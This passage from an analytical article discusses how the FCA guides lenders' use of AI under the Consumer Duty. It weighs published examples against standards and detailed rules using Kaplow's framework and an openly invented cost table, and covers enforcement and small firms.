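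The examples therefore show where the FCA is likely to look for breaches. According to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, lawyers expect it to use supervision and enforcement against failings it has found at more than 200 firms. Lawyers have an interest in such warnings. The FCA's chief executive told MPs in October that his priority was to use existing powers to the full, but he had not yet shown what that meant for AI. But Mondaq also advises firms to check their policies against the examples, even though these set no new expectations.

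The boundary is less clear in the speech that the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, gave on the same day. The Paypers reports her as saying that firms' incident reporting must extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Firms already have a general duty to tell the FCA anything it would reasonably expect to know. A firm could reasonably decide either way whether that duty covers a case in which a limit stopped an agent from paying the wrong customer.

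### When examples cost less than rules

*Rules versus Standards*, a 1992 paper by the legal economist Louis Kaplow, compares two kinds of law. A rule, such as a speed limit of 70 miles an hour, settles what people must do before they act. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves a court or an official to decide afterwards what it required. Rules take more work to write, because the authority has to investigate and settle the details in advance, but less work to use, because people don't each have to work out what they mean. Rules therefore make more sense when many people face the same question, and standards when cases are rare or differ widely.

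The Consumer Duty is a standard in this sense, and published examples fall between a standard and a rule. Suppose that each lender spends £30,000 on advice about what the Consumer Duty requires of its AI. Examples would cost the FCA £500,000 to produce and reduce each lender's bill to £15,000. A detailed rule would cost £2 million, including the consultation, and reduce the bill to £5,000. The table gives the total cost with these invented figures.

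| Lenders that face the question | Standard alone | Standard with examples | Detailed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | **£0.6 million** | £0.8 million | £2.1 million |
| 100 | £3.0 million | **£2.0 million** | £2.5 million |
| 400 | £12.0 million | £6.5 million | **£4.0 million** |

With these figures, examples are cheapest for between 34 and 149 lenders. Technical change limits how many lenders can use a rule before it goes out of date. If 100 lenders a year face the question and the answer stays the same for four years, a rule is cheaper than examples. If a new kind of system makes the rule obsolete after one year, examples are cheaper.

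This comparison favours examples for AI agents, which barely existed in finance when the PRA wrote SS1/23. It favours rules for explaining credit refusals, because hundreds of lenders refuse people every day, the question of what to tell them is largely the same each time, and American lenders have worked under a detailed rule since the 1970s. The comparison leaves out the harm to customers when a firm misreads its duty. Counting that harm would strengthen the case for rules wherever it is serious.

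Guidance also suits a varied industry. A trading firm, a mortgage lender and a small insurance broker can draw different lessons from the same examples, whereas one rule for all three would have to be vague or full of exceptions. One respondent to DP5/22 pointed out that the EU's draft law ranked systems by their effect on people, and so might not treat algorithmic trading as high-risk even though such trading could threaten financial stability. A supervisor that publishes guidance can add a trading example without amending a statute, and a firm can use the guidance without first deciding whether its system is AI.

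### Speed, enforcement and small firms

Guidance is easy to revise, but an authority can also put off writing it. Respondents asked for live guidance and examples of best practice in answers that the authorities published on October 26, 2023. The FCA published its examples a week short of three years later, after pressure from MPs. It was not obliged to act sooner and is not obliged to update them. An authority can withdraw guidance just as freely, as the American agencies did in 2026 with their 2011 guidance on models, which several respondents had praised.

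Frequent revision creates work for firms too. A lender that copies a good example in 2026 may find in 2028 that the FCA regards the practice as poor, and then have to rebuild its system. The lender has some protection, because under the FCA's penalties manual the regulator does not take action over behaviour that it considers in line with the guidance and supporting material of the time.

A standard is harder to enforce than a specific rule. If a rule required lenders to test their refusal letters on customers every year, the FCA would only have to ask for the test report. Without such a rule, the FCA has to show that a lender's failure to test fell short of the Consumer Duty, and the lender can reply that its approach was proportionate. Customers cannot sue a firm for breaching the Consumer Duty, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers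 and firms.

Firms disagree about how much guidance they want. *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, a submission to the Mills Review by the financial industry lobby group TheCityUK, reports that some members valued non-binding examples based on scenarios, while others wanted clarification only where evidence showed a clear problem. A few respondents to DP5/22 feared that more guidance on senior managers' duties would duplicate or confuse what already existed. Firms that have already paid for an interpretation of their duties have little to gain from official guidance that might differ from it.

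Small firms have the most to gain from clear expectations. In 2023 many respondents thought that such expectations would help competition, because uncertainty is a greater burden for smaller firms. An advice bill of £30,000 is trivial for a large bank, but it could be most of one employee's annual salary at a lender with ten staff. Such a lender may give up a useful model, or use one without being sure that it has understood its duties. The FCA wrote a separate section for smaller firms in each of its three areas, and according to National Law Review these firms can govern AI well with a few targeted controls. The FCA says that controls should be proportionate, but the lender still has to decide which ones are enough, and it may not find out that it judged wrongly until a customer complains or a supervisor contacts it.
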